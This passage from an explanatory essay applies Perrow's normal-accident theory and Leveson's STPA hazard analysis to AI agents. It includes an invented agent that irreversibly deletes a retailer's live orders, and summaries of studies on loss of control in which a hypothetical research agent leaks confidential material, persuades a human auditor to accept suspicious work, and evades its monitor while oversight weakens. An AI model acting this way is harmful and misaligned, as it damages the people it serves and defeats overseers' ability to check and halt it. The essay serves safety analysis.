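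Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's chart with accident rates. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest corner, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The second comparison is unfair because Perrow treated chemical plants as complex. He also never claimed that system accidents were frequent. But Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which he concedes that he may have inferred coupling from a rough idea of how often accidents happened. If he did, the chart cannot explain those accidents.

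Their most important criticism for AI is that Perrow's definitions start from parts that fail, but an accident can happen without any failure. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs in 1999, the movement produced a false signal, as was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every component had worked as specified. An AI agent could likewise follow its instructions exactly, use only the permissions it has, and still destroy valuable records.

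In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson call Perrow "overly pessimistic" because the only remedy he considers is adding back-ups. He was right that back-ups can cause harm. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or limit the damage from accidents they didn't predict, for example by putting lifeboats on ships.

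### Safety as a control problem

In Leveson's alternative, each level of a system, from the legislature down to the machine, must enforce constraints on the level below and needs feedback to know whether they are being met. Every controller, human or computer, bases its decisions on its understanding of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. If that model is wrong, a decision that makes sense according to it can be dangerous.

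Dulac and colleagues illustrate this with the contaminated water supply of Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to tell the ministries about bacteria in the water, so officials lost the information they needed for oversight. They were still responsible for safe water, so a chart of responsibilities alone would not have revealed the problem.

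The scheme also covers the relationship between manufacturers and operators. Leveson and colleagues draw one chain of control for developing a system and another for running it, with information passing between them. The manufacturer has to tell its customers what its safety analysis assumed about maintenance and use, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The customers have to report how the system performs. Leveson and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers share a process. Each may think another is taking the necessary action.

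### The steps of the analysis, with an example

Leveson's procedure for finding such gaps before an accident is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps.

1. Analysts list the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint.
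2. They draw the control structure, showing who gives orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. They examine each order, or control action, for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for the causes of each unsafe action.

In an invented example, a furniture retailer builds an agent on a hosted model and connects it to its warehouse's live order database. The day before a sale, an employee asks the agent to clear out old test orders. The loss to avoid is customers not receiving furniture they have paid for. The hazard is a deletion that the retailer cannot reverse before the warehouse needs the records, so the constraint is that the agent must not be able to make such a deletion.

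The developer controls the model, the retailer controls the agent's instructions and permissions, and the employee sets the task and can approve or stop it. The developer can see the commands the model produces, the retailer can see the database, and the employee sees the agent's summary of its work. For each of the three, the table gives one unsafe action of each kind.

| Kind of unsafe action | Developer | Retailer (deployer) | Employee (user) |
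|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken | Does not warn customers that the model tends to delete too much | Does not require approval for large deletions | Does not stop the agent when the number of deletions looks wrong |
| Taken when it does harm | Releases an update that makes the model interpret "clear out" more broadly | Gives the agent permission to delete live orders | Approves a deletion that includes real orders |
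| Wrong time or sequence | Announces the update after it takes effect | Connects the agent before testing the back-ups | Presses stop after the deletion has finished |
| Wrong duration | Supports the old version for too short a time for customers to test the new one | Leaves a temporary permission in place for months | Approves all commands for the rest of the day |

The agent also sends commands to the database, so STPA treats it as a controller, which the four-question test does not. But analysts must also find the causes of the agent's unsafe commands, and many of those causes lie with the people who built it, connected it or set its task.

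If the employee stops the agent too late, STPA distinguishes four kinds of cause. She may have had accurate information and still hesitated, perhaps because her manager wanted the job finished before the sale. Her information may have been wrong or late, for example if the screen showed only the agent's description, "removing test orders". The order to stop may not have reached the database, because the button halted the model but not the commands already in the queue. Or the order may have arrived, but the database could not restore what it had already deleted. The retailer was responsible for the screen, the button and the database. If the agent's description was false, the developer may share responsibility for the second cause.

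A more alert employee might not have helped much. If the agent deletes 500 orders a second and she needs 20 seconds to notice and react, 10,000 orders are gone before she stops it. The retailer could instead loosen what Perrow calls the coupling by making the database keep deleted orders for a week. This would protect customers whichever party had made the mistake.

### Two applications to frontier AI

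Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published sketch of a safety argument. In the hypothetical scenario, a developer uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. Mylius listed six possible losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on the hazard that the agent would send confidential material out of the company. He examined the causes of four unsafe actions.

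In one case, staff detect an attempt but delay the shutdown because the company wants the research finished, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, an order to erase the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nobody checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor to accept work that would otherwise have seemed suspicious. Of these failures, only the software bug is a component failure in the usual sense.

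Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. His evidence is limited, because the sketch he used for comparison was not meant to be complete and no second team looked for causes by another method. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might produce similar results. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had contributed to major incidents. According to Google, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four of those incidents. The pilot suggests that the method takes modest effort, but Google's engineers could study their real systems. Mylius had only a scenario, so he could not tell how likely the causes he found were at an actual developer.

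In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied three methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They reconstructed the company from laws and from documents that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had published. They looked for ways people could lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

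One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is related to STPA and looks for gaps in a plan. With it they identified 15 controllers, including monitoring models and human code reviewers, and about 50 points where the published plans were incomplete or inconsistent. Developers had described technical controls in some detail. But Carlucci and colleagues could not find out who was responsible for

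- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use;
- pausing or restricting a model that is already in use;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, yet outsiders cannot tell who does them. Carlucci and colleagues point out that developers may have assigned all four tasks without publishing the names.

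They also report that a senior safety officer can authorise a model's temporary use before a full audit. They overstate the contrast when they say that nobody has a matching power to reduce its use, because their own list of controls includes the same officer's power to restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The clearer gap is that they name nobody who can pause a model already in use. OpenAI's new pause rule for the most severe alerts partly fills this gap.

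Their STPA analysis, like Mylius's, included a shutdown that comes too late. The safety team may recognise the danger but have to follow a slow procedure, or the alert may wait in a queue. In the published accounts they used, a person might review a case about 30 minutes after the agent had finished. That is quick for a human investigation, but an agent can make many changes in that time.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with controls that work as designed but weaken through ordinary use. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. Staff grant more exceptions and remove alerts that seldom find anything, so several safeguards loosen at once. The company installs a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. The agent's code accumulates until reviewers use it as the standard for judging the agent's next contribution.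 Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

They could not establish whether any of this happens. FRAM is meant for observing people at work, and they had only descriptions of how the work should go. It also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, which would be false if an agent were evading its monitor. They did not rank the hazards, because developers do not publish the incident data this would require. They warn that using language models to suggest some of the scenarios may have affected which ones they considered. They propose that developers give an auditor the full data and publish summary figures, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention or the number and age of permission exceptions.

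Both papers draw the system boundary around the developer. This is reasonable for internal deployment, but it leaves out customers like the furniture retailer. Analysing that arrangement properly would require records from both companies.

### Central and local decisions

A diagram of who can act does not show who should decide. Perrow's dilemma was that tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires local judgement. *High-reliability organizations* describes how researchers who study unusually safe organisations favour giving authority to the people closest to the danger. On an aircraft carrier, one of their examples, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

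Leveson and colleagues reply that the sailor can only decide to abort a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off from another runway, and such near misses have happened. The pilot cannot solve that problem alone. The airport has to change its procedures or its runways to make aborting a landing safe.

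An employee's authority to stop an AI agent similarly depends on whether stopping is safe. The furniture retailer's agent can abandon a sales report at any point. But if it stops halfway through moving orders to a new database, warehouse staff may find some orders in both databases and others in neither. Only the retailer knows what the warehouse needs, so it has to design a safe stopping point. It can then let any employee stop the agent, but let only someone who knows the wider situation restart it or give it more permissions.

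The developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model centrally, but it doesn't know which customers could carry on without the agent. If it withdraws a model at midnight, a retailer may lose only a few hours' work, while a hospital may have nobody on duty who can do the job by hand. Deployers therefore have to prepare for a sudden withdrawal. They also have to decide which data the agent may use and which of its actions need approval, because the developer doesn't know what the data mean to the business.

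Some decisions need information from both the developer and its customers. When a developer replaces a flawed version of an agent, it knows how dangerous the flaw is, and each customer knows how long it will take to test the replacement. The developer could set a short deadline for a serious flaw and a longer one for a minor flaw, and let customers switch the agent off if they are not ready in time. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy decides whether and when to replace it.

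### Duties and incentives

The objection is right about preventing accidents. Someone trying to protect the retailer's orders would learn more from the table of unsafe actions than from a ruling on who the operator is. But Perrow also compared industries, and a control structure is not enough for that, because it shows who has which duties but not whether the industry's incentives lead its members to perform them. Two retailers could have identical diagrams, each with a stop button for every employee. If one pays its staff for each task they finish, its employees will probably use the button less.

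Leveson and her colleagues do take such pressures into account. Dulac and colleagues modelled the space shuttle programme before the loss of Columbia in 2003. In the model, successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often, while budget cuts reduced safety work. Accidents did not follow immediately, so managers could believe that the cuts had done no harm. Among other solutions, the researchers suggest having an outside body enforce safety standards, so that managers cannot relax them when work falls behind schedule.

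Rushing may also save less time than managers expect. In a simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers had to redo more of their work. The design also became much less safe. If the same were true of AI developers, some of their production pressure would be a mistake that better planning could correct. But NASA was not racing commercial rivals, and an AI developer may gain a lot from finishing even slightly earlier.

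Such models can show how pressure weakens controls, but their users have to specify the pressure. Estimating its strength in a particular industry means examining who pays for accidents, who investigates them and what happens to people who stop the work. Perrow distinguished these matters from complexity. In *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, a retrospective essay in The Montreal Review, he explains that he usually analysed organisations in terms of power but thought Three Mile Island needed a different explanation. He reserved the term "normal accident" for accidents where everyone had tried hard to be safe, and excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima.

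An assessor can combine the two approaches by asking what each party gains by neglecting a duty in the control structure. A developer that does not warn customers about a model's tendency to delete too much avoids discouraging them. The retailer saves staff time by leaving a temporary permission in place. The employee who approves a doubtful deletion avoids an argument with her manager on the day before the sale.
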